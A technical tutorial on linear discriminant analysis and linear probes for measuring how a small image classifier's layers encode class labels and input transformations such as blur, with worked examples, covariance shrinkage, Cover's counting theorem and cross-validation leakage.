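# Linear discriminant analysis as a test of what a network's layers separate: input transformations and class labels across depth

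## What is asked when a hidden layer is probed for transformations and classes?

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a statistical method for telling groups apart using several measurements. Given measurements of flowers, for example, it finds the weighted sum that best distinguishes one species from another. Researchers apply LDA and other linear classifiers to the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its answer. They record those numbers at one layer, label each recording with a fact about the input, and check whether a linear rule can recover the label. Repeating this at each layer shows where in the network the fact becomes easy or hard to recover.

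In networks that classify images, a useful pair of facts to probe for is the class of the object in the picture and the transformation, such as a blur, that someone applied to the picture beforehand. Engineers train the network to name the class but not to report the transformation.

### A small image classifier

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers z, forms weighted sums of them and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function:

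layer(z) = g(Wz + b)

Here W holds the weights, b holds constants called biases, and g is often a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next, and the layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, most layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. One set of weights produces a map of numbers, which are high wherever the picture contains the pattern those weights match. The output channel for one set of weights is called a unit, and each number it produces for a given input is called an activation.

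Take a small network of this kind that sorts colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into ten classes. It has three convolutional layers, then a step that averages each map of the third layer into a single number, then a final layer that turns those averages into ten scores, one per class. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, use the word checkpoint for a point in a network at which they gather activations. The small network has four:

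| Checkpoint | Units | Map per unit | Activations per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first convolutional layer) | 16 | 32 × 32 | 16,384 |
| 2 (second convolutional layer) | 32 | 16 × 16 | 8,192 |
| 3 (third convolutional layer) | 64 | 8 × 8 | 4,096 |
| 4 (averages) | 64 | one number | 64 |

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

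### One set of photographs, two sets of labels

A transformation is a defined change to an input image. Engineers call these changes augmentations when they add the transformed copies to the training data, and Kharyuk and colleagues give several reasons for doing so. Geometric changes keep a network from relying on where an object sits in the frame, colour changes keep it from relying on lighting, and blurring makes it more resistant to motion blur. The extra variety also reduces overfitting, where a network fits the quirks of its training images and does worse on new ones. But flipping photographs top to bottom is of little use, since cameras are rarely upside down, and too much augmentation of a small dataset can obscure the real variation in it.

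Ideally, the network's answer stays the same when an image is transformed, but often it changes. Kharyuk and colleagues tested AlexNet, an early and much-studied convolutional network, on photographs from the ImageNet collection. It correctly classified 56.3% of plain images, 49.1% of rotated ones, 45.1% of blurred ones and 34.0% of greyscale ones. Mirroring the images horizontally made almost no difference (56.2%).

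Suppose the small network is given 1,000 new photographs, 100 from each class. Each comes in four versions: plain, blurred, rotated by 20 degrees and in greyscale. All four get the same crop, because rotation leaves empty corners and a classifier could identify the rotated images from those corners alone. At every checkpoint, each image produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, so the 4,000 images give 4,000 vectors per checkpoint.

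Each vector can be labeled by class or by transformation. The classes form ten groups of 400 vectors, so a random guess is right 10% of the time. The transformations, counting "plain" as one, form four groups of 1,000, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. The raw accuracies are a poor basis for comparison because 40% is four times chance for class but only 1.6 times chance for transformation. Every photograph appears once in each version, so knowing an image's class doesn't help predict its transformation, or vice versa.

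The classifier that does the sorting is a probe. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, define it as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of target features, within limits on the form that the mapping may take. The network itself stays fixed throughout. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, placed at many points to take readings without disturbing anything. A linear probe gives each label k a score,

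score_k = w_k · h + b_k

where h is the activation vector and w_k and b_k are the probe's own weights and constant for that label, and it predicts the label with the highest score. Two labellings at four checkpoints make eight probes.

A probe with no limit on its complexity would reveal little about any particular layer. The pixels already contain whatever information the later layers use, so a strong enough classifier could read the class directly from the input. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", since being able to decode objects from the retina would not mean that the retina recognises them. A linear probe tests whether weighted sums of the activations are enough to pick out the label. The last layer of the small network computes just such sums, so a linear probe is a natural choice, at least near the output. Most hidden layers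 feed into a nonlinear step, so for them a linear probe is a rougher approximation of the next computation.

The answer also depends on how the experimenter defines the label. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were 62–75% accurate. When the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone", from the perspective of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% at one of the middle layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. In the photograph example, "rotated" means that these pictures were rotated by 20 degrees, and a result for that label may not hold for other angles.

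### Separable is not the same as decodable

Two groups of activation vectors are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them without error. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. More than two groups are linearly separable if some set of linear scores, one per group, ranks the correct group first for every vector.

A label is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it better than chance on held-out vectors, which were not used to fit the probe. Brain researchers usually apply the same standard, as *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes. They fit on one part of the data, test on the rest, and check whether the average accuracy is statistically above chance.

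Neither property guarantees the other. A transformation probe that scores 40% on held-out images shows that the label is decodable, though the groups overlap heavily. Groups can also be perfectly separable when the label is not decodable. At checkpoint 1, each of the 4,000 images is a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. When the dimensions outnumber the points, a linear rule can (barring coincidences) fit any labelling, even a random one. The 4,000 points would therefore be perfectly separable under random labels, but a probe for those labels would still score at chance on new images. The same holds at checkpoints 2 and 3, but not at checkpoint 4, where each image has only 64 numbers.

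Published work often uses the two terms interchangeably. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, a study of neurons in monkeys, reports that linear decoders could to an extent recover whether an object was animate and how large it was in real life, and says this suggests that the two properties are "linearly separable, or partially untangled", fairly early in visual processing. Alain and Bengio likewise refer to a degree of linear separability, which they measure by a probe's error. This shorthand is harmless as long as the reader remembers that the evidence is an accuracy, usually well below 100%.

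### Invariance, and why a classifier need not have it

A representation is invariant to a transformation if it stays the same when the input undergoes that transformation. It is equivariant if it changes, but in a predictable way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, put both into one formula. Write φ(x) for the activations that image x produces and gx for the transformed image. The representation is equivariant to g if there is a map M_g, the same for every image, such that

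φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x)

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which M_g changes nothing. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, so when an object moves to the right, the activations it produces in each map move to the right too. Averaging each map into one number, as at checkpoint 4, removes most of the position information, so the result is close to invariant. Some features in a layer may stay constant under a transformation while others change, so *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) defines invariance separately for each feature.

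If checkpoint 4 were perfectly invariant to blur, every blurred photograph would yield the same 64 numbers as its plain version, and no probe could tell the two groups apart. But a probe at chance doesn't establish invariance, because it compares groups of images rather than each image with its own altered copy. Lenc and Vedaldi's example is a hand-designed image description that records edge directions cell by cell. Mirroring a picture reorders the entries, so the vector of each image changes, often a lot. Yet if objects in the collection face left as often as right, and nothing else reveals the mirroring, the mirrored and unmirrored groups contain the same kinds of vector and a probe stays at chance.

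Many people reasonably expect a classifier's deeper layers to keep less information about the input transformation and to separate the classes better. A blurred photo of a dog has the same label as a sharp one, so the network seems to have no use for information about the blur. Lenc and Vedaldi report a general belief that deep convolutional networks become more invariant with each layer, but they call invariance a design aim that a given architecture "may or may not" achieve. Early measurements were mixed. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) summarises one study in which invariance rose with depth and another in which it peaked in the middle layers.

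The expectation may not hold, because the training loss depends only on the output. Alain and Bengio point out that the loss directly encourages separability only at the last layer, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. In the small network, the final layer computes ten scores, Wh + b, from the 64 activations h at checkpoint 4. Adding a vector v to h leaves all ten scores unchanged whenever Wv = 0. Since W has only ten rows, the vectors v that satisfy this fill a space of at least 64 − 10 = 54 dimensions. Suppose blurring a photograph always shifted its activations by the same sizeable v within that space. The blur would then be easy to detect at checkpoint 4, but the network's scores and loss would be the same as if it ignored blur. Training on blurred copies would not change this, because the loss would still depend only on the scores.

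A network need not use this room, and averaging, shrinking maps and a limited number of units all push towards discarding detail. Whether the detail survives has to be tested, and similar tests in the brain have produced some surprises. *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* found that brain scans of late visual areas predicted an object's position about as accurately as scans of early areas did. Researchers had often assumed that the late areas lose information about position, because single neurons there respond to objects across a wide part of the visual field. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, showed two macaque monkeys striped patterns in one of two orientations. Their classifier identified the orientation correctly about 66% of the time from the first visual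 area of the cortex and about 60% of the time from the last stage they tested, against a chance level of 50%. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, linearly decodable information about an object's vertical position was even 20.5% higher in monkeys with object training than in monkeys without it. Brains are not image classifiers, but these results make it hard to assume that recognising objects entails losing information about the transformation.

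### Where the method came from

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the linear discriminant in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936). He used the sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. In *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (1938), he described the discriminant as the linear function of the observations that best discriminates between chosen classes.

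Neuroscientists later applied such classifiers to brain recordings. Ritchie and colleagues recount a 2001 study in which Haxby and colleagues could tell from activity patterns that a person was looking at a face, even after leaving out the region that supposedly specialised in faces. Cox and Savoy (2003), in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, used LDA and another kind of classifier to sort patterns of activity in the human visual cortex. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, explain the reasoning with an example in which a person looks at blue circles and red squares. A classifier learns from some of the recordings and then has to beat 50% accuracy on the others. Repeating the test across brain regions or moments in time shows where or when the information is available. Probing a network follows the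 same reasoning but repeats the test across layers.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the probing of artificial networks to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from the vectors that represent words in language software. Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image classifiers a year later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing networks, but warns that a successful probe does not show that the network relies on what the probe can read. Linear probes remain a standard point of comparison, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests newer designs against them. Alain and Bengio fitted their probes by minimising a loss, much as one trains the last layer of a network. LDA instead computes its flat boundaries directly from the mean of each group and a single estimate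 of how the activations spread around those means.

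## How does linear discriminant analysis separate groups?

Suppose we compare plain and blurred versions of the photographs using only two of the 64 units at checkpoint 4, and blurring raises unit 1's average activation by 1 but does not change unit 2's. Within each version, both units have a variance of 1 and their activations have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because bright photographs raise both.

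The simplest probe uses only unit 1 and puts a threshold halfway between the two means. Each mean is then half a standard deviation from the threshold. If the activations follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, this probe misclassifies about 31% of the images.

LDA scores each image by h₁ − 0.9h₂ instead. The mean scores of plain and blurred images still differ by 1, because the mean of unit 2 is the same in both. But subtracting 0.9h₂ cancels most of the variation the two units share. Within each version, the variance of the score is 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so its standard deviation is about 0.44. Each mean is now 1.15 standard deviations from the threshold, and the error falls to about 13%.

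### Fisher's ratio

Fisher's criterion turns this trade-off into a number for every possible direction. A direction v is a list of weights, one per unit, and the score of an image is v · h. Suppose n images fall into K groups. Group k has n_k images and a mean activation vector μ_k, and μ is the mean of all the images. Two matrices describe the data:

S_W = (1/n) × sum over images of (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ

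S_B = (1/n) × sum over groups of n_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

(For any vector u, uuᵀ is the square table with u_i × u_j in row i and column j.) S_W is the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary and co-vary around the mean of their own group. S_B is the between-class scatter, which describes how far the group means lie from one another. Along direction v, the scores have variance v · S_W v within the groups, and the group means have variance v · S_B v. Fisher's criterion is the ratio of the two:

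J(v) = (v · S_B v) / (v · S_W v)

In the two-unit example, with equal numbers of plain and blurred images, J is 0.25 for unit 1 alone and 1.32 for LDA's direction.

To find the best direction, set the gradient of J to zero. The result is

S_B v = J S_W v

Mathematicians call this a generalised eigenvalue problem. Its solutions are particular directions, the eigenvectors, and the number attached to each one, its eigenvalue, equals the ratio J along that direction. With two groups, S_B v always points along the difference between the means, δ = μ₂ − μ₁, so the best direction is

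v ∝ S_W⁻¹ δ

In the example, S_W has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 off it. Multiplying its inverse by δ = (1, 0) gives (5.26, −4.74), which has the same direction as (1, −0.9).

With more than two groups, LDA can find several useful directions. *Optimal Projections for Gaussian Discriminants* (2020) describes them as the leading eigenvectors of S_W⁻¹S_B. At most K − 1 of them have a ratio above zero. The deviations of the K group means from the overall mean, weighted by group size, sum to zero, so any one can be computed from the others and they span at most K − 1 dimensions. If all the group means coincide, S_B is zero and LDA finds no direction. For the photographs, the K − 1 limit leaves three directions for the four transformations and nine for the ten classes. LDA's predictions at checkpoint 4 depend on the 64 activations only through these directions.

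The direction with the highest ratio isn't always the most useful one. *Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Dorfer, Kelz and Widmer, 2015) trained networks to make these eigenvalues large. When the objective was to maximise the average eigenvalue, training mostly increased the largest one, which pushed apart classes that were already separate and did little to separate neighbouring classes that overlapped. A plot of the first two discriminant directions can mislead in the same way, because one distant group may dominate it.

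S_W also depends on which labels the experimenter uses. The total covariance of the 4,000 activation vectors is S_W + S_B, and it is the same for both sets of labels. Differences between dogs and cars count toward S_W when the probe sorts by transformation, and the effect of blur counts toward it when the probe sorts by class. So a layer that pushes the classes far apart increases S_W for a transformation probe, but only along the directions in which the class means differ.

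### Gaussian groups with one shared covariance

A second derivation gives both directions and thresholds, whereas Fisher's ratio gives only directions. *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov, 2026) describes the model behind this derivation. Each label k occurs with probability π_k, and the vectors with that label follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ_k and a covariance matrix S_W that is the same for every label.

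Bayes' rule then says which label is most probable for a given vector h. Taking logarithms and dropping constants, it is the label with the highest value of

log π_k − ½ (h − μ_k) · S_W⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

Multiplying out the second term produces −½ h · S_W⁻¹ h, which contains h squared. Since S_W is shared, this piece is the same for every label and can't affect which one wins. Without it, the score is

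score_k = (S_W⁻¹ μ_k) · h − ½ μ_k · S_W⁻¹ μ_k + log π_k

This is a linear probe with weights w_k = S_W⁻¹ μ_k and the remaining two terms as its constant b_k. Quadratic discriminant analysis gives each group its own covariance matrix, so the squared terms do not cancel and the boundaries are curved.

The experimenter fits LDA by direct calculation, estimating π_k as the share of images with label k and μ_k as the average of those images, then pooling each image's deviation from its group mean to get S_W. Bolatov and colleagues point out that Fisher's criterion leads to the same boundaries under the Gaussian model. When they fitted artificial data both ways, the classifiers matched.

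Real activations are rarely Gaussian. For example, a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero produces many exact zeros and a long tail of positive values. Fisher's ratio does not assume Gaussian data, and the accuracy of an LDA probe on held-out images is a fair measurement whatever the distribution. But when the activations are not Gaussian, LDA is no longer guaranteed to be the best linear rule.

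The Gaussian model also gives a formula for the error. The Mahalanobis distance Δ between two groups is the distance between their means in units of the within-class spread:

Δ² = δ · S_W⁻¹ δ

Along LDA's direction, the two means are Δ standard deviations apart. With equally common groups the threshold is halfway, Δ/2 standard deviations from each mean, so the share of errors is

Φ(−Δ/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A distance of 1 gives 31% errors, 2 gives 16%, 3 gives 7% and 4 gives 2%. In the two-unit example, Δ² = 1/0.19 = 5.26 and Δ = 2.29, which gives the 13% found earlier. With more than two groups, each pair has its own distance, and Φ(−Δ/2) is the error for a choice between those two alone. Adding up these pairwise errors for one group gives an upper limit on how often LDA mislabels it, provided the groups are equally common.

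### The same gap between means, with a different spread

It helps to break Δ² into parts. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular axes along which the activations vary independently of one another, in the sense of having zero correlation. If u_j is the j-th axis of S_W, with length 1, and s_j is the variance along it, then

Δ² = sum over j of (δ · u_j)² / s_j

In the two-unit example, one axis is the sum of the units, with variance 1.9, and the other is their difference, with variance 0.1. The means are equally far apart along both axes, but the sum contributes 0.26 to Δ² and the difference contributes 5.

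A second informative unit can make the groups harder to separate. Suppose instead that blurring raised the averages of both units by 1. The ordinary distance between the means would grow from 1 to 1.41, but the whole gap would lie along the noisy axis, so Δ would drop to 1.03 and LDA would misclassify 30% of images.

The same thing happens in trained networks. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent the numbers 0 to 999. A model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each number. These vectors partly repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into repeating waves, shows this repetition as sharp spikes. Some researchers had taken such spikes as evidence that a model had learned something about the structure of numbers, such as their last digit.

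Fu and colleagues proved that when numbers are grouped by their last digit, the total power of the period-10 waves (counting their harmonics) is proportional to the sum of the diagonal of S_B. The power therefore measures how far apart the group means are but does not account for S_W. They also trained several networks of around 300 million parameters on the same text and fitted linear probes to predict a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 (about 87% accuracy) for a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and at chance for an LSTM, an older design.

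Yet the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer. The largest eigenvalue of S_W⁻¹S_B, Fisher's best ratio, was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM. The LSTM's largest within-class variance along any axis was 8,569 times its smallest, and the digit means differed along axes where that variance was large. When Fu and colleagues added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, this variance ratio fell to 1,048 and the probe's score rose to 39. The shortcuts may have changed other things too, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the covariance than the theorem is.

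They also constructed a case with a single feature that makes the point without any training. Give each number n the value

5 × (last digit of n) + B × (number of full tens in n)

Changing B shifts all ten group means equally, so S_B stays the same. With B = 0.03, the numbers ending in each digit form a tight cluster, and a linear probe can separate all ten clusters. With B = 50, the values run in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. A linear probe with ten labels can cut a line into at most ten intervals, and each interval contains the digits in nearly equal numbers, so the probe can't classify more than 10.9% of the numbers correctly.

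Probe accuracy can drop from one layer to another even if the group means have not moved closer together, because the spread around the means may have grown or turned towards the direction in which they differ.

### Why large weights do not locate the label

In the two-unit example, LDA gives unit 2 a weight of −0.9, nearly as large in magnitude as unit 1's, although blurring never changes unit 2's mean. A large weight therefore does not show that a unit encodes blur.

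Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers against taking a large weight as evidence that a channel contains the signal. In their example with two recording channels, the group means differ by 3 in the first channel and do not differ in the second. Given the covariance, the best weights are (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first. The second channel alone had a correlation of 0.04 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel and 0.92 for the LDA score. In a simpler case, one channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best rule subtracts the second from the first, which gives them weights of equal size. Two nonzero weights therefore show only that at least one of the channels contains the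 signal.

The reverse mistake is possible as well, since a channel that does contain the signal can have a small weight.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear probes. Instead of the weights v, look at the covariance between each channel and the probe's score. For a single direction this is

a = S v

where S is the total covariance of the data. They call a the activation pattern, and in their example it comes out proportional to (1, 0), which correctly singles out the first channel. The correction is still in use. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because the raw weights partly serve to cancel correlated noise.

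The weights of a two-group LDA probe are S_W⁻¹ δ, where δ is the difference between the group means. Multiplying these weights by the total covariance gives the probe's activation pattern, which is proportional to δ. An experimenter can compute δ without fitting a probe.

### Other linear probes

A nearest-mean probe assigns each vector to the group whose mean is closest in ordinary distance. With two groups, it is the same as a mean-difference probe, which scores each vector along δ and puts the threshold halfway between the scores of the two means. LDA reduces to these probes when the experimenter replaces S_W with a multiple of the identity matrix, which treats all units as uncorrelated and equal in variance. Diagonal discriminant analysis, which *Gene ranking and biomarker discovery under correlation* (2009) presents as a special case of LDA, keeps each unit's variance but sets the correlations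 to zero. In the two-unit example, all three methods use only unit 1 and misclassify 31% of the images.

Logistic regression fits the weights directly by lowering a loss on the training labels, without assuming how the activations are distributed. If the groups are Gaussian with a shared covariance, it finds the same direction as LDA given enough data, though LDA usually needs fewer examples. Logistic regression is often safer if the groups have different covariances or extreme values. A vector far out on the correct side of the boundary barely affects its fit, but in LDA the same vector can shift a mean and inflate S_W.

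LDA can be about as accurate as a network's own output layer. Dorfer and colleagues fitted LDA to the top hidden layer of an ordinary network trained to classify handwritten digits. LDA misclassified 0.39% of the test digits, and the output layer misclassified 0.37%. With 10,000 more training images, the error rates were 0.30% for LDA and 0.34% for the output layer.

Ignoring the covariance can worsen the separation much more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probed three language models for whether an answer was true and whether a review was positive. They measured how often a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one, where 50% is chance. This happened 60–89% of the time with the mean-difference direction and 96–98% of the time with the best directions that accounted for the covariance.

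In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues probed the language model Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether it would obey a developer or a user when their instructions conflicted. At the best layer for each method, the mean-difference probe was 81% accurate, logistic regression 92% and LDA 97%. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts, without the activations, reached 80%, so the mean-difference probe added almost nothing. The three methods also found very different directions. On average, the cosine between the LDA and mean-difference directions was 0.02, which is close to a right angle, and between LDA and logistic regression it was 0.30, so more than one direction can predict the outcome accurately.

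The difference between the means is still useful because S_W describes one set of inputs, and cancelling shared noise only helps if the noise is shared in the same way in new data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, therefore use the plain mean difference as their general-purpose probe for true and false statements. They add the covariance correction, which turns it into LDA, only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They also criticise unpenalised logistic regression because it tends towards the boundary with the widest margin when the training groups can be separated without error. This can tilt the boundary away from the direction that represents truth if another feature overlaps with that direction.

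*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that logistic and mean-difference probes performed similarly on medical questions in most writing styles, but in one style the mean-difference probe was better in all four models. The mean difference can also be the better choice for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it does. Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than the directions that probed best were.

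When comparing layers of one network on one kind of image, the new images come from the same distribution as those used to fit the classifier, which favours LDA or logistic regression. LDA also has no learning rate or stopping point to choose, so these can't differ between layers and distort the comparison. However, it needs a usable estimate of S_W, which is hard to get at most layers.

### When activations outnumber images

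At checkpoint 4, S_W has 2,080 distinct entries (64 variances and 2,016 covariances), and 4,000 images are plenty to estimate them. At checkpoint 1, there are 16,384 activations, so S_W has about 134 million distinct entries to estimate from the same 4,000 images.

Each image's deviation from its group mean is a single vector, and the deviations within each group add up to zero, so 4,000 images in four groups give at most 3,996 independent deviations. At checkpoint 1, the estimated within-class variance is exactly zero in the remaining 12,388 dimensions. LDA has to divide by that variance, which requires inverting S_W, but S_W has no inverse and more precise arithmetic wouldn't change that.

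Along such a direction, all the training images of a group have the same score. If the group means differ there, Fisher's ratio is infinite, but random labels would produce the same accidental separation (Cover's counting theorem gives the frequency).

Limited data causes problems for LDA even while S_W is still invertible. Dorfer and colleagues note that estimates from limited data make the large variances too large and the small ones too small, and LDA puts the most weight on directions with small variance. The three common remedies can give quite different probes.

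The pseudo-inverse inverts the variances that are above zero and ignores the directions where the variance is zero, so LDA never uses the directions that separate the training images perfectly. But it still inverts every tiny variance as if it were accurate, and these variances distort the result most when the number of independent deviations is close to the number of activations. In the small network this happens at checkpoint 3, which has 4,096 activations per image and 3,996 independent deviations. A probe that uses the pseudo-inverse could do worse there than at the checkpoints on either side, and the dip would look like a property of the network.

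**Shrinkage** replaces S_W by S_W + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. This adds the same amount to the variance in every direction, so no direction has zero variance and the inverse exists. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed it in 1989 as part of regularised discriminant analysis. When λ is very large, the result is the mean-difference direction. Sadeghi and Becker show that when λ is tiny and S_W has no inverse, the direction approaches the part of δ that lies outside all the training deviations. The pseudo-inverse discards exactly this part, so the shrinkage and pseudo-inverse directions are at right angles.

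A moderate λ avoids both extremes. Sadeghi and Becker set λ relative to τ, the average variance per dimension, and their probes worked best near λ = τ, where S_W and a perfectly even covariance get equal weight. A single raw value of λ would not have suited every model, because τ was about 0.01 in one and 4,000–7,000 in another. The layers of a single network can also differ in scale, so using the same raw λ at every checkpoint may shrink the covariance heavily at some and hardly at all at others.

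Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activations vary most, ignoring the labels. The experimenter keeps a limited number of these directions and runs LDA on the activations projected onto them. S_W will normally have an inverse if the number kept is no more than the number of images minus the number of groups. But the label may depend on a direction with little variance, which this step discards.

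The two-unit example shows what each choice does to the answer when the true covariance is known:

| Method | Weights on units 1 and 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 1, −0.9 | 13% |
| LDA with shrinkage, λ = τ | 1, −0.45 | 21% |
| Mean difference | 1, 0 | 31% |
| First principal component only | 1, 0.87 | 39% |

Shrinkage makes the probe worse here because there is no estimation error for it to correct. With thousands of activations and few images, it usually corrects enough error to outweigh that loss. The principal component does worst because it follows the variation that the two units share, which has little to do with blur. The discarded component would have misclassified only 16% of the images.

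## How is the probe run at each layer, and what counts as above chance?

For the small network, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run all 4,000 images through the trained network and save the activations at every checkpoint. Crop, resize and save the four versions of each photograph in the same way, so that only the transformation distinguishes them.
2. Reduce the activations to a manageable number, for example by averaging each map into one number per unit.
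3. Divide the 1,000 photographs into five folds of 200, with 20 photographs from each class in every fold. Put all four versions of a photograph in the same fold.
4. Set one fold aside and fit LDA to the other four. Use only those four folds to choose the scaling, the principal components and the amount of shrinkage as well.
5. Predict the labels in the fold left out. Do the same for each fold in turn, so that every image gets one prediction from a probe that has seen no version of its photograph.
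6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at each checkpoint, once for the transformation and once for the class, with the same photographs in the same folds.
7. Compare each accuracy with chance, then compare the checkpoints with one another.

Steps 3 to 5 are five-fold cross-validation. Step 1 matters because a probe will use any difference between the groups, including how the files were saved. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a probe separated captions from two different sources with an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Once both groups had the same formatting, the AUC fell to 0.730.

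### Training accuracy in a wide layer

*Cross-validation*, part of the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, points out that a model that merely repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly on them but fail on new data. A linear probe can do much the same if given enough activations.

Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem (1965) gives the exact number of labellings that a linear rule can fit. Take p points in N dimensions, and suppose that they are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of these that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

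C(p, N) = 2 × sum over i from 0 to N − 1 of (p − 1 choose i)

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one point at a time. For some labellings of the first p points, a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point. A slight tilt then puts the new point on either side, so each of these labellings produces two labellings of p + 1 points. Every other labelling produces only one, because all its separating boundaries leave the new point on the same side. Forcing the boundary through a particular point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) labellings count twice. This gives

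C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and repeating the step from a single point, which has two possible labels, leads to the formula. The underlying geometry is much older. Cover and Efron credit Steiner with a proof in two and three dimensions in 1826.

If there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and C(p, N) equals 2^p, so a linear rule can fit every labelling. With twice as many points as dimensions it can fit exactly half, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes, and the share then falls towards zero. (A probe's constant b_k acts as one extra dimension.)

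The first AlexNet checkpoint that Kharyuk and colleagues recorded has 46,656 activations per image. A linear probe can separate 1,000 images in general position under any labelling, so 100% training accuracy is guaranteed. It would take about 93,000 images before half of the possible labellings could not be separated.

Real activations need not be in general position. When they are not, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) show in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the rank of the data, the number of independent directions the points span, limits the number of labellings a linear probe can separate. This limit often rules out very few labellings, since 1,000 linearly independent vectors have rank 1,000 and still allow every labelling. Exact copies do rule some out. If a photograph was already black and white, its plain and greyscale versions produce identical activations,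 so no probe can tell them apart.

The count also shrinks if every transformed version of an object must get the same label, as in a class probe. According to *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021), the relevant count is then the number of dimensions left after averaging over the transformations. Suppose the versions of each photograph include every possible shift, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. For an ideal convolutional layer, averaging over these shifts leaves only the mean of each map, so the 16,384 activations at checkpoint 1 would count as only 16 dimensions.

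Training accuracy is misleading in narrow layers too. If an experimenter randomly shuffles the labels of the 2,000 plain and blurred images before fitting LDA, the probe will still classify about 54% of its training images correctly with 16 activations per image, and about 57% with 64. Training accuracy on these shuffled labels will therefore rise with depth if deeper layers have more activations.

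### Keeping versions of a photograph together

If the experimenter split the 4,000 images at random, ignoring which photograph each came from, about 99% of test images would have another version of the same photograph in the training folds. The other version has the same class but always a different transformation label. A random split therefore tends to raise class accuracy and lower transformation accuracy, which is the pattern many people expect to find in deep layers.

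Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, used a probe to detect whether a text contradicted what a language model had learned in training. Each example came in two versions, one with a contradiction and one without. When a random split separated the two versions between the training and held-out sets, held-out accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping both versions in the same set raised it to 56%.

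Leakage that raises scores can hide real differences between methods. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares ways to detect a language model's wrong answers to questions about scientists, with several questions about each person. When all questions about a person stayed on the same side of the split, one method had an AUC of 0.908 and a small neural network probe had 0.765. Under a random split, the scores were 0.917 and 0.904, so the two methods looked almost equally good.

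The size of the effect is hard to predict. In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied photographs of computer hardware, for which a random split would leave 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. Near-duplicates raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when a model had labelled the test images, but by less than 0.1 when people had. One likely reason is that the labelling model repeated its mistakes on near-identical images, so a classifier could learn those mistakes from the training copies.

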